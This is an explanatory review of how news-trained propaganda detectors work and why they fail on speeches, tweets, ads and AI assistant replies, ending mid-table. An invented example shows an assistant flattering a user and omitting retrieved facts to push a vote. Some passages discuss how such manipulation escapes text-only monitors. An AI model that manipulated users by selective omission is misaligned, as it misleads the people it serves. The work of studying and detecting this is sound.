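# From news propaganda to chatbot replies: what breaks when manipulation detectors change domain

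## How news propaganda detectors work and what they assume

Propaganda detection is a branch of natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language. Its programs mark the articles, sentences or phrases in which a writer appears to be swaying readers by unfair means. The field developed around news. Researchers collected articles, paid people to label them or borrowed labels from organisations that rate news outlets, and trained classifiers on the result. Some of these programs are in regular use. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one for journalists and fact-checkers, part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. It highlights sentences that contain any of 23 persuasion techniques.

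Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about politics, health and money. An assistant's replies can also mislead or pressure a user, and one option is to run existing propaganda detectors on them. Whether that works depends on what the detectors learned from news articles and how much of it still holds in a conversation.

### Propaganda, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, fair or unfair. A doctor who lays out the evidence for a vaccine is persuading, and so is a salesman who lies about a car. Manipulation is a narrower category of influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, often covertly. This is a common starting definition, though philosophers disagree about whether it covers every case. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives everyday examples that involve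 only two people and no mass media. In them, Irving wants Tonya to do something. He might heighten a fear she already has, or nag her. He might make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice (gaslighting), or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses (emotional blackmail).

Detection researchers often quote the definition of propaganda in O'Donnell and Jowett's *How to Analyze Propaganda* (2018), a "deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that serves the propagandist. O'Donnell and Jowett consider deliberate purpose the essence of propaganda and warn that identifying it takes considerable investigation. This is hard for software because writers rarely state their purpose in the text.

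Scholars disagree about the size of propaganda's audience. The University of Illinois' collection of definitions, *What is Propaganda?*, includes one by Ellul from 1965, in which an organised group works on a "mass of individuals", and one by Smith from 1989, which allows the target to be a single person. Detection research has mostly assumed a large audience. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) follows Clyde Miller, who drew up a well-known list of propaganda devices in the 1930s. On this view, people can recognise propaganda by its persuasive function, its sizable audience, the agenda of a particular group behind it, and its faulty reasoning or emotional appeals.

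In an invented example, a town is about to vote on selling its water utility to a private company. A columnist writes, "Only a fool would leave our water with the crooks at City Hall. Sell now, before they poison us all." A resident asks an AI assistant what to weigh up before voting, and mentions a worry about burst pipes. The assistant replies, "That's a thoughtful question, and reasonable people disagree. Since reliability matters most to you, a sale may be the better fit, as private operators have often replaced old pipes faster. I can help you write to your councillor in support." In this example, water bills rose steeply after most such sales. The documents the assistant retrieved include this fact, but its reply leaves it out. Both texts push readers towards the sale. The columnist's insults and threats are visible in the text, but the reply's main fault is an omission, which a reader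 can't detect from the reply alone.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so somebody has to choose the labels. Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019), in *Proppy*, trace one of the founding lists of propaganda devices to the US presidential campaign of 1936, which drew scholars' attention to the candidates' language. Miller published a list of seven devices the following year. They include name calling, the testimonial, the bandwagon (everyone else is doing it) and card stacking, which means emphasising or suppressing facts to favour one side. Later lists have 24, 69 and 89 items, partly because authors categorise the same techniques differently.

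Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues labeled the articles in their QProp corpus by outlet rather than by reading them. They downloaded 51,294 articles from 104 news outlets, covering October 2017 to December 2018. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate news sources, listed ten of the outlets as propagandistic, so they labeled all 5,737 articles from those ten as propaganda and the 45,557 articles from the other 94 as trustworthy. Researchers call this shortcut distant supervision.

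Labelling articles by outlet produces errors in both directions. Da San Martino and colleagues point out that propagandistic outlets sometimes run straight news to build credibility, and that respectable outlets occasionally run a piece with an agenda. For *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had expert annotators re-read 500 randomly chosen QProp articles and kept the 481 on which at least two annotators agreed. The annotators judged 135 of these (28%) to be propaganda, while the outlet labels would have predicted about 11%. If the sample resembled the corpus, at least about 80 of those 135 articles came from outlets with a clean rating. A classifier may also simply learn each outlet's house style, and scores did fall when Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues tested classifiers on outlets absent from an older training corpus.

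For the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators read 451 news articles and mark the exact passages that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. These are rhetorical devices such as loaded language (using words with strong emotional implications), appeal to fear (building support for an idea by instilling anxiety about the alternative), and straw man (replacing an opponent's position with a similar one that is easier to refute). The team had tried crowdsourcing first, but found that the average annotator was unlikely to call a text propaganda if it agreed with her own views. The professionals spent 395 hours marking 7,485 passages, averaging 47 characters, or roughly half a sentence.

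The list includes only techniques that occur in journalistic articles and that an annotator can judge from the text alone. It excludes card stacking because showing that a writer has hidden something takes outside evidence. The invented reply about the water utility would go undetected for the same reason.

Even trained annotators often disagreed. Before discussing their markings, two pairs of annotators scored only 0.30 and 0.34 for agreement on which passages to mark, using gamma, a strict measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Usually one annotator had missed a passage that the other had caught; they seldom disagreed about which technique it was. After discussion the scores rose, to as much as 0.76 between an annotator and the final version. The techniques are also unevenly spread. Loaded language (2,547 instances) and name calling (1,294) make up half of the marked instances, while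 straw man has only 15, so a classifier trained on this corpus learns mostly from short, charged phrases.

The list of techniques kept changing. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a public contest in which research teams built detectors for the same data, had 536 articles with 8,981 marked passages in 14 classes. By 2023, the organisers of another SemEval contest were using 23 techniques in six groups, such as attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, and now called them persuasion techniques. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for annotating about a thousand documents in six languages. Annotators should leave a passage unmarked if they are in doubt. They should not use outside knowledge to decide whether a passage contains a technique, or confuse the job with fact-checking, because a writer can make a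 true claim in a manipulative way. They can use the label "Other" for passages that seem persuasive but fit nothing on the list.

### From a sentence to a label

A news-trained detector is a classifier trained on labelled news articles or sentences from them. Most recent detectors start from a general language model that has already learned patterns of word use from a large body of text. Standard choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its later relative RoBERTa. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on the much smaller set of labelled news. Yu, Da San Martino and Nakov (2019) describe this approach in *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News*.

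Take the columnist's second sentence, "Sell now, before they poison us all." The program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer every vector picks up information from the others, so "poison" ends up with different numbers in this sentence than in the instructions on a tin of rat bait. The final vector of the marker token, *h*, stands for the sentence as a whole. A last layer multiplies *h* by a small table of weights *W* and adds a constant *b*:

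*z* = *Wh* + *b*

The result *z* consists of two scores, *z*₁ for "contains propaganda" and *z*₀ for "does not". A standard formula turns them into a probability:

*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁))

If *z*₁ is 2 and *z*₀ is 0, then *p* is about 0.88. The program flags the sentence when *p* is above a threshold, typically 0.5. In the browser tool that Milner and colleagues describe, the classifier computes a confidence score for each sentence-technique pair, and the user can adjust the threshold with a slider.

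The weights come from the labelled examples. For each training sentence the right answer *y* is either 1 or 0, and *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) has the usual rule: a sentence counts as propaganda if it contains at least one marked passage. The training procedure computes a loss,

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* is close to the right answer and grows quickly as *p* moves away from it. It then shifts all the weights, including those inside BERT, a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set several times. Since marked sentences are the minority, Da San Martino and colleagues gave them extra weight in the loss.

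To find the exact passage and name its technique, the model classifies every token as one of the eighteen techniques or none. In the design that performed best in Da San Martino and colleagues' experiments, the model also computes a weight from its classification of the whole sentence and multiplies each token's scores by that weight. If the model rates the sentence as unlikely to contain propaganda, the weight is near zero and the model flags almost nothing in it.

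The program receives only the words of the text and classifies them using the patterns that separated the two classes during training. It isn't given the writer's name, the reader's situation, the question that the text answers, or any facts about water bills.

A zero-shot detector uses a general language model without labelled examples. The user describes the techniques in a prompt and asks the model whether a text contains them. This avoids training on news, but a prompt that copies a list of news techniques has the same omissions as the list.

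### Precision, recall and the always-yes baseline

To test a detector, researchers run it on texts whose labels people have already settled, and count three things: the positives it flags correctly (TP), the clean texts it flags by mistake (FP) and the positives it misses (FN). Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of positives that the detector finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

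recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.55.

An F1 score means little without a floor to compare it with. The simplest floor is a program that flags everything. Call the share of positives in the test set π. Since the program misses nothing, its recall is 1, and since it flags every text, its precision is π. Putting these into the formula gives

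F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On a balanced test set, where π is 0.5, the always-yes baseline has an F1 score of 1/1.5, or 0.667. A detector that scores 0.65 on balanced data therefore does worse than labeling every text positive regardless of its content. When only 5% of the texts are positive, the same baseline scores 0.095, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of positives are not directly comparable.

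In the test part of the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, 23.9% of the sentences contained a technique, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.386. Plain BERT reached 0.577 and the best design 0.610, which is clearly better than that baseline but still far from reliable. When the program had to find the passage and also name the technique, the best F1 was 0.226. The 23-technique classifier in Milner and colleagues' tool has an F1 of 0.418 on its pooled decisions across nine languages, but 0.237 when every technique counts equally, which suggests that it does worse on the rarer ones.

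Jose and colleagues report much higher figures. They trained six separate yes/no classifiers, one for each of six common techniques, to decide whether a sentence contained the technique but not to locate it. The average F1 was 0.82. Their detector for whole articles reached 0.98, but part of that score could reflect differences between the two corpora that supplied most of the articles. Of the 485 propaganda articles, 350 came from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, and of the 359 other articles, 346 came from QProp. A program that could only tell the two corpora apart would score about 0.83, so the detector had presumably learned something more.

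Early scores for zero-shot detection were poor. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested models from early 2024 on six techniques. GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt averaged an F1 of 0.13, about the same as the 0.14 of the 2019 design. The 2024 models are long out of date, so the result is only of historical interest.

### Kinds of domain shift

All these scores come from news. Domain shift is a difference between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts people use it on. Let *x* be a text and *y* its correct label. P(*x*) describes how often each kind of text appears, P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a given text deserves a given label, and P(*y*) is the overall share of each label. Any of these can change between training and use, and the new texts can also need labels the detector doesn't have.

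| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The wording, P(*x*), while the right label for a given text stays the same | A writer threatens readers with ruin in calm, hedged prose; it is still an appeal to fear |
| Concept shift | The right label for the same text | "Act now, there is no alternative" is a false dilemma in a column about war, and sound advice to someone with chest pain |
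| Prior shift | The share of manipulative texts, P(*y*) | One sentence in four contains a technique in the news test set, and perhaps one in a thousand in ordinary chatbot replies |
| Label gap | A tactic occurs for which the detector has no category | A companion chatbot's replies turn curt whenever the user mentions other friends |

These problems need different fixes. Under covariate shift, the old definitions still apply, and fresh examples in the new style may be enough. Concept shift takes more work because people have to relabel texts for the new setting. To fix a label gap, someone first has to notice the missing tactic and define it, because more data with the old labels won't add a label for it.

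Prior shift, a change in how common manipulation is, can sharply reduce a detector's precision even if it still catches the same share of manipulative texts and wrongly flags the same share of clean ones. Consider a detector that catches 80% of manipulative texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On 1,000 texts, half of them manipulative, it would raise 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.89. If only ten of the 1,000 were manipulative, it would raise eight correct flags and 99 false ones, for a precision of 0.07. A higher threshold would improve precision but lower recall somewhat, and choosing it well requires an estimate of how common manipulation is in the new setting.

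Moving a detector to a new domain usually involves several of these shifts at once. For example, prior shift rarely occurs alone, because a lower share of manipulative texts also changes the overall mix of wording.

### What the detectors take for granted

The annotation rules assume that manipulation shows in the wording. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues restricted themselves to propaganda that a program can spot by analysing a document in isolation, and the rules of Piskorski and colleagues forbid annotators to use outside knowledge. These limits make the labels easier to check and are fair to a program that sees only the text. A domain with different wording produces covariate shift, and a detector trained on words like "crooks" and "poison" has few familiar cues when a fear appeal is phrased politely. For the invented assistant reply, though, new examples would not be enough. A careful annotator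 who followed the news rules would have no grounds to mark the missing bills, so a detector trained on her labels would learn not to flag such replies. That omission is therefore part of the label gap, even though Miller had a name for it in 1937.

News detectors also assume that the text addresses a public. The definitions in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus refer to "the target audience" and to anxiety or panic "in the population". A newspaper prints the same sentence for everyone, so an annotator can label it without knowing who is reading. An assistant's reply is written for one person and depends on what that person wrote. "Since reliability matters most to you" is attentive if the user said so, but a nudge if the user only mentioned burst pipes in passing. The correct label may therefore differ even though the words are identical, which is concept shift. A detector that receives only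 the reply, without the conversation, cannot distinguish the two cases.

Concluding that a text is free of manipulation because a detector found none assumes that the detector's list of techniques is complete. A negative result from a classifier with 23 techniques means at most that it found none of those 23, and the label gap is the manipulation that the list leaves out. The compilers of the lists did not claim they were complete, as the "Other" label shows, and *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, from a later contest on Slavic languages, adds false equivalence and appeal to pity, for a total of 25. If researchers were still finding techniques to add for political texts, lists drawn up for news are unlikely to cover private conversation. Irving's sulking, for example, has no entry of its own on any of them.

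Finally, much of the work infers the author's interest from the outlet. QProp labels each article with its outlet's rating. Annotators read the articles in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, but outlet ratings determined which articles they read, and 82.5% came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers propagandistic. Piskorski and colleagues likewise chose sources to get mostly polarised content, rich in persuasion techniques. Selecting articles this way is a sensible use of annotators' time, but it guarantees a prior shift when the detector is applied to more ordinary text. When reputation supplies the labels, it replaces the investigation of purpose that O'Donnell and Jowett ask for. An assistant's good and bad replies come from the same source, so a source rating can't be used to label them. Someone has to read each reply and, in the case of the water utility, also know what happened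 to the bills.

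## What happened when detectors moved from news to speeches and social media

News-trained detectors did badly on unfamiliar text years before anyone tried them on chatbot replies, even when that text was also news. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which Rashkin and colleagues trained a classifier on short word sequences to sort articles into propaganda, trusted news, hoaxes and satire. The classifier performed well only on articles from outlets it had seen in training. Speeches and tweets usually differ more from news articles than one outlet's articles differ from another's, so there was reason to expect detectors to do even worse on them.

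### News, speeches and tweets

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, measured how much worse detectors perform when they move between news, speeches and tweets. They assembled five datasets: 7,798 news articles, 7,876 sentences from other news articles, 288 political speeches, 24,934 sentences from speeches, and 17,926 tweets. Half of the texts in each dataset count as propaganda.

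The datasets differ in what they count as propaganda, though. Human annotators labeled the news sentences, while the news articles got their labels by distant supervision. Every speech by Joseph Goebbels or Donald Trump counts as a positive example and every speech by Winston Churchill or Barack Obama as a negative one, although Wang and colleagues concede that all four gave some propagandistic speeches. The positive tweets come from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, and the negative ones are ordinary tweets from June 2009. A classifier can separate many of these tweets by topic, since the 2016 US election was hardly discussed in 2009. A low transfer score can therefore mean that the classifier failed on new wording or that the two datasets use different definitions of propaganda.

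The team compared four classifiers, all simpler than BERT. Logistic regression gives each word or other feature a weight and adds the weights up. A support vector machine (SVM) also weighs features, but it places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. An LSTM is a neural network that processes words in order. LSTMR is the team's own variant of the LSTM, designed for transfer. It trains on pairs of texts, learning to give the more propagandistic one a higher score, *s*₊, than the other, *s*₋. The loss for a pair is (1 + *s*₋ − *s*₊)/2, and it counts only while it exceeds 0.4, so a pair stops affecting the training once *s*₊ exceeds *s*₋ by 0.2. This cutoff was meant to keep the network from fitting noisy labels too closely.

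Logistic regression trained on news articles reached an F1 of 0.93 on news, but only 0.65 on speeches and 0.51 on tweets. The scores on speeches and tweets are below the 0.667 that a classifier would get by always answering yes.

Several other transfer scores in the study are slightly above that baseline, but most of them belong to classifiers that flagged nearly everything. Precision and recall give this away. On balanced data, the share of clean texts that a classifier wrongly flags is recall × (1 − precision) / precision, which gives the last column here:

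| Trained on → tested on | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (flags everything) | Always-yes | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 100% |
| News sentences → speeches | Logistic regression | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.670 | 99% |
| News sentences → news articles | LSTM | 0.503 | 0.998 | 0.669 | 99% |
| News articles → news sentences | LSTMR | 0.530 | 0.951 | 0.680 | 84% |
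| News articles → speeches | Logistic regression | 0.510 | 0.889 | 0.648 | 85% |
| News articles → tweets | Logistic regression | 0.571 | 0.454 | 0.506 | 34% |
| Tweets → news articles | LSTMR | 0.646 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 37% |

A logistic regression classifier trained on news sentences flagged as propaganda all 144 speeches by Goebbels and Trump and about 142 of the 144 by Churchill and Obama. The other three classifiers gave similar results. Length is a likely cause, because a long speech will almost always contain some of the words that mark a single sentence as propaganda. The same classifier flagged a smaller share of shorter texts, about a third of the tweets and half of the speech sentences.

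Wang and colleagues single out the transfer from news articles to news sentences as their best result. Its F1 of 0.680 is only 0.013 above the baseline, and the classifier labeled about 55% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The transfer from tweets to news articles has a lower F1, 0.658, but it is clearly the better detector because it labeled about 65% of the articles correctly. F1 ranks the two in the wrong order because a classifier can score higher on balanced data by flagging too much.

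Three scores are much higher. After training on speech sentences, logistic regression reached 0.80 on whole speeches, the SVM 0.88 and LSTMR 0.79. But the sentences and the speeches came from the same four politicians, so this was hardly a new domain. More varied training data didn't help. When the team added the speeches and tweets to the news articles used for training, logistic regression's score on the news sentences fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

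### What the classifiers had learned

Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression on the news sentences, leaving out proper nouns, to find the words most characteristic of propaganda. These included "absolutely", "shocking", "lies", "devastating" and "ridiculous". The most indicative word categories were emotion in general, negative emotion, anger, swearing and certainty. This is roughly what one would expect from annotations dominated by loaded language and name calling. The classifier had learned to recognise heated writing, which overlaps with propaganda in partisan news but much less in other settings, such as speeches in which a wartime prime minister has honest reasons to call something devastating.

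The list also contains "american", "administration" and "political", which are topics rather than techniques. Names are the most topic-specific cues, and the team tested their influence by deleting them. Within tweets, the F1 of logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.76, so some of its original score had depended on whom the Russian accounts wrote about. Within news articles, F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

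Deleting names also lowered F1 when the classifier moved between domains, for example from 0.51 to 0.43 for the transfer from news articles to tweets. Precision on the tweets hardly changed (0.571 with names, 0.569 without), while recall dropped from 0.454 to 0.341. On the other three test sets, precision rose slightly without names. The classifier without names flagged fewer texts, but about the same share of those it flagged were propaganda, so names seem to have made it more likely to flag both propaganda and ordinary political talk. Wang and colleagues interpret their results differently, concluding that names supply context a detector needs.

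### Facebook ads in an Australian election

Newer language models did not remove the problem. In *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2026) built a detector from XLNet, a relative of BERT. They trained it on the French news articles from the 2023 SemEval contest, machine-translated into English, with labels for the contest's 23 persuasion techniques. On the contest's English test, it did slightly better than two leading systems with three to four times as many parameters. They then collected 56,958 political Facebook ads that ran around the May 2022 Australian federal election. A political scientist labelled 658 sentences from the ads, 368 as persuasive and 290 as neutral.

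On a test set of 165 of these sentences, the news-trained detector was right 59% of the time, with an F1 of 0.55. Labeling every sentence persuasive would have been right about 56% of the time. When the team trained the same model on the other 493 sentences, accuracy rose to 82% and F1 to 0.82. Because the test set is small, either accuracy figure could be off by six to eight points, but the 23-point gap is far too large to be luck.

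The choice of model mattered much less than the source of the training examples. Meguellati and colleagues tested five classifiers, which all scored between 55% and 59% after training on news and between 76% and 82% after training on ads. Even an SVM, a method from the 1990s, scored 76% after training on a few hundred labelled sentences from ads, well above XLNet trained on a much larger set of translated news articles.

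Some of the improvement may come from learning the annotator's definitions rather than the language of advertising. The political scientist looked for the five most common techniques and finished before the contest data came out, whereas the contest's annotators used all 23. The team reduced both sets to yes/no labels to make them comparable, but a sentence that appeals to authority could still be labeled persuasive in one set and neutral in the other. The experiment can't separate the effect of any such concept shift from that of the new wording.

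Even the retrained detector often mistook neutral sentences for persuasive ones when they contained polite phrases or referred to the future, which would be a drawback in a chatbot monitor.

### Fine-tuned detectors against prompted models

Labelling 493 sentences is manageable, but someone has to do it again for every new domain. A prompted language model needs few labels or none. If such models also transfer better than fine-tuned ones, they are the obvious choice for text as different from news as chatbot replies. Researchers have reported results on both sides, but many of their comparisons don't measure transfer.

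Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, provide some of the clearest evidence against fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It scored 0.57 there, 0.31 on arguments before the US Supreme Court, and 0.29 on a collection of arguments about general topics, some of them written by language models. A version trained on the court arguments fell from 0.69 to 0.17 on Reddit. With only two examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, beat the fine-tuned models in three of their four transfers, although its scores ranged from just 0.13 to 0.39.

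The labels in that study record whether an argument worked. A Reddit argument counts as persuasive if the original poster declared a change of mind, and a courtroom argument if that side won the case. Lawyers can lose because the law is against them, however good their rhetoric. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuned models failed to transfer when predicting whether an argument would succeed, which is a different task from spotting a technique.

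A much-quoted result on the other side comes from Jose and Greenstadt's 2024 study, in which the best GPT-4 prompt had an average F1 of 0.16 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa system had 0.67. NYU's announcement, *Large Language Models fall short in detecting propaganda*, presents this as general models losing to specialised ones. Both were tested on news, so the result doesn't show how well either transfers to other domains. The comparison is probably unfair even within news. The RoBERTa system came from the 2020 SemEval contest, where Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues entered two tasks, as they explain in *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020). One task was to find the passages that contained propaganda, while the other was only to name the technique in passages that people had already marked.

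GPT-4's prompts required it to find the phrases itself. The 0.67 almost certainly comes from the naming task, because the team's official F1 for finding passages was 0.49, according to the results table in *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a rival team's paper. The 2019 BERT design is a fairer comparison because it also had to find its own passages, and it did about as well as GPT-4.

Later studies tested both kinds of model on the same tasks. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of 14 techniques appear anywhere in a news article. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, given a plain prompt, scored 0.636, matching the 0.632 of a fine-tuned DeBERTa, another BERT relative. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.516. Fine-tuning kept a lead on single sentences in *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of English and Arabic texts.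 On the yes/no question in English, a fine-tuned model scored 0.735, against 0.657 for GPT-5 and 0.673 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both prompted without examples. The fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, so the comparison shows the effect of training on labelled examples more than a difference between BERT and chatbots. Its training and test sentences also came from the same collection, which is the easiest case for fine-tuning.

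Fine-tuned models can also keep an advantage after they move. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting biased sentences in news. The fine-tuned models lost 15 to 21 points when they moved to a second corpus, but RoBERTa still scored 0.70 there, against 0.54 for a version without task-specific training. The zero-shot models were small BERT-type models, so the test doesn't show how a frontier model would have done.

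The closest thing to a direct test is a 2025 contest on detecting persuasion in Slavic languages, described in *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025). Teams could train on data from earlier contests, much of it news, plus about a thousand paragraphs closer to the new material. The test texts were parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, and news articles in Russian. Most teams fine-tuned BERT-type models. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, instead prompted two of OpenAI's smaller models, gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini.

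Fine-tuned models were better than the prompted model at detecting whether a paragraph contained any technique. The organisers' simple fine-tuned baseline scored between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the language, while the prompted model scored between 0.62 and 0.83. In Slovene, 32% of the paragraphs were positive and flagging every paragraph would score only 0.49, so the baseline's 0.85 is a real success. In Russian, 75% were positive, so flagging every paragraph would score 0.86, which is higher than the baseline's score and just below the winning system's 0.87. Jose and Greenstadt attribute their low recall partly to a minimal prompt that told the model to answer yes only if it was at least 99% confident.

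The order reversed when the systems had to name the techniques. The prompted models came first or second in all five languages when every decision counted equally, and first in four of the five when every technique counted equally. The second measure gives rare techniques as much weight as common ones, and a fine-tuned model has few examples of rare techniques to learn from. No system reached 0.5 on either measure, and Piskorski and colleagues consider performance on even the easier techniques "below usable levels".

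These results make it hard to claim that either fine-tuned or prompted models are better in general. Fine-tuned models did well at yes/no detection in a new setting when they had some examples from it, while prompted models did better at telling techniques apart. None of these studies compares a detector trained only on news with a current frontier model on unfamiliar text, using the same technique labels.

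Prompting doesn't remove the dependence on charged words, either. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) tested four small and mid-sized language models on tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. Before fine-tuning, all four tended to flag tweets that combined the war with words such as "Nazi", even when the writer was reporting or criticising the rhetoric. After fine-tuning on 210 labelled tweets, false alarms fell sharply, and most of those that remained were on heated borderline cases, such as explicit claims of genocide.

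## News-trained detectors applied to text written by language models

A detector trained on news written by people could misclassify news written by a language model. In March 2026, Jose and colleagues published the closest thing to a direct test. They ran their two detectors on news articles that they had asked three language models to write, some as propaganda and some as neutral reports.

### Articles written to order

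One detector classifies whole articles and had an F1 of 0.98 on news. The other is a set of six sentence classifiers, with an average F1 of 0.82, that each detect one technique: name calling, loaded language, doubt (questioning someone's credibility), appeal to fear, flag-waving (playing on strong national or group feeling), and exaggeration or minimisation. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.76 for doubt to 0.92 for flag-waving. These scores seem to be averages over sentences with and without the technique, because the F1 for name calling (0.84) is lower than both its precision (0.86) and its recall (0.85), which is impossible for a single class. If so, the 0.667 floor for always answering yes doesn't apply to them. To reduce false alarms, the team counted a technique only if its classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.90.

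Jose and colleagues went back to QProp, the news collection labeled by outlet, for topics. They took 1,000 articles from its test portion, 553 that their detector classed as propaganda and 447 that it did not, and had GPT-4o mini reduce each to a short thesis. One thesis is that Bahrain is ready to welcome more Filipino workers and will protect their rights. Another concerns Brexit, customs arrangements and the Irish border.

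OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 (the small, 8-billion-parameter version) and Mistral Small 3 then wrote articles from these theses. The propaganda prompt instructed the model to turn the thesis into an extreme stance, use only facts that supported it, ignore opposing views and write in a "passionate and urgent tone". The neutral prompt instructed it to present all viewpoints evenly, remove emotionally charged language and attribute claims only to credible sources. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the propaganda prompt, so the test covers only models that complied, and all three are now well behind the best models.

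The article detector flagged these shares:

| Model | Articles written as propaganda | Articles written as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% (80 of 553) |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% (49 of 200) |

The detector separated the two kinds of article almost perfectly when GPT-4o wrote them. Both prompts drew on the same pool of theses, so topic probably explains little of the difference. But the false alarm rate depended heavily on which model wrote the text. If that is also true of assistant replies, a company that finds few false alarms on one assistant cannot assume it will find few on another, or on the next version of the same one.

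The 77% for Llama is more likely due to the model than to a weakness in the detector, since a small model may write something mild when asked for something extreme. Three annotators labelled a random sample of 200 Llama articles without seeing the detector's results. One read all 200, and the other two read 100 each. The detector flagged all 72 articles that the first annotator considered propaganda. Each of the other two considered 42 articles propaganda, and the detector flagged 41 of them in each case.

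The annotators disagreed more about the detector's false alarms. The first rejected 13 of 85 flags, the second rejected none of 41, and the third rejected 3 of 44. Overall agreement between the detector and each annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. Agreement between annotators was slightly lower, at 0.81 for one pair and 0.85 for the other.

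Agreement was this high partly because the detector had learned from the annotators' own judgments. The annotators were two of the paper's authors and a member of their lab, and the same three people had labelled the QProp articles in the detector's training data. The check shows that the detector applied their standard consistently to one model's articles, but outside annotators might have used a different standard. Nobody checked the articles by GPT-4o or Mistral in this way, although Mistral had the most false alarms.

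Some of those apparent false alarms may be correct, because a model that starts from a one-sided thesis can keep the slant while following the instruction to sound neutral. The annotators' sample mixed articles from both prompts, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged neutral articles were flagged correctly.

Jose and colleagues also used the detector to test whether further training could stop Llama from writing propaganda. Their best method, ORPO, trained the model on pairs of articles about the same thesis, rewarding the neutral version and penalising the propagandistic one. The share of flagged articles fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of detected techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. Two annotators read 50 of the new articles, and one judged 49 of them free of propaganda and the other all 50. This suggests that the model had not merely learned to avoid charged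 words.

### How close the test was to the training data

The detectors probably succeeded largely because the test texts resembled their training data. The language models wrote news articles on topics from the same collection that had supplied part of that data. The propaganda prompt also asked for much of what annotators mark in news, such as urgency, bold claims and extreme positions. Llama's propaganda articles contained about 24 detected techniques each and its neutral ones between two and three, a clearer separation than most real texts show.

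The set-up does resemble one real use of language models. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets for a pro-Russian influence operation. On 50 of the sites, they found that the model had left traces of the operators' instructions in the text. One article included a ten-point checklist generated by the model. The tasks listed as done included condemning President Macron, describing Putin positively and removing all references to other media. A news-trained detector is a reasonable tool for detecting such a campaign, since the genre and intent match its training. An assistant answering a question about a mortgage normally has no such instructions and isn't writing news.

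### Technique counts in human and machine propaganda

Jose and colleagues used the sentence classifiers to compare how often each technique appears in human and machine propaganda. They first checked the classifiers against the annotators on the 200 Llama articles. The agreement figures below are weighted kappas for the number of times a technique occurs in an article.

| Technique | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between classifier and annotators | Use by models, compared with human propaganda |
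|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 | Higher for all three |
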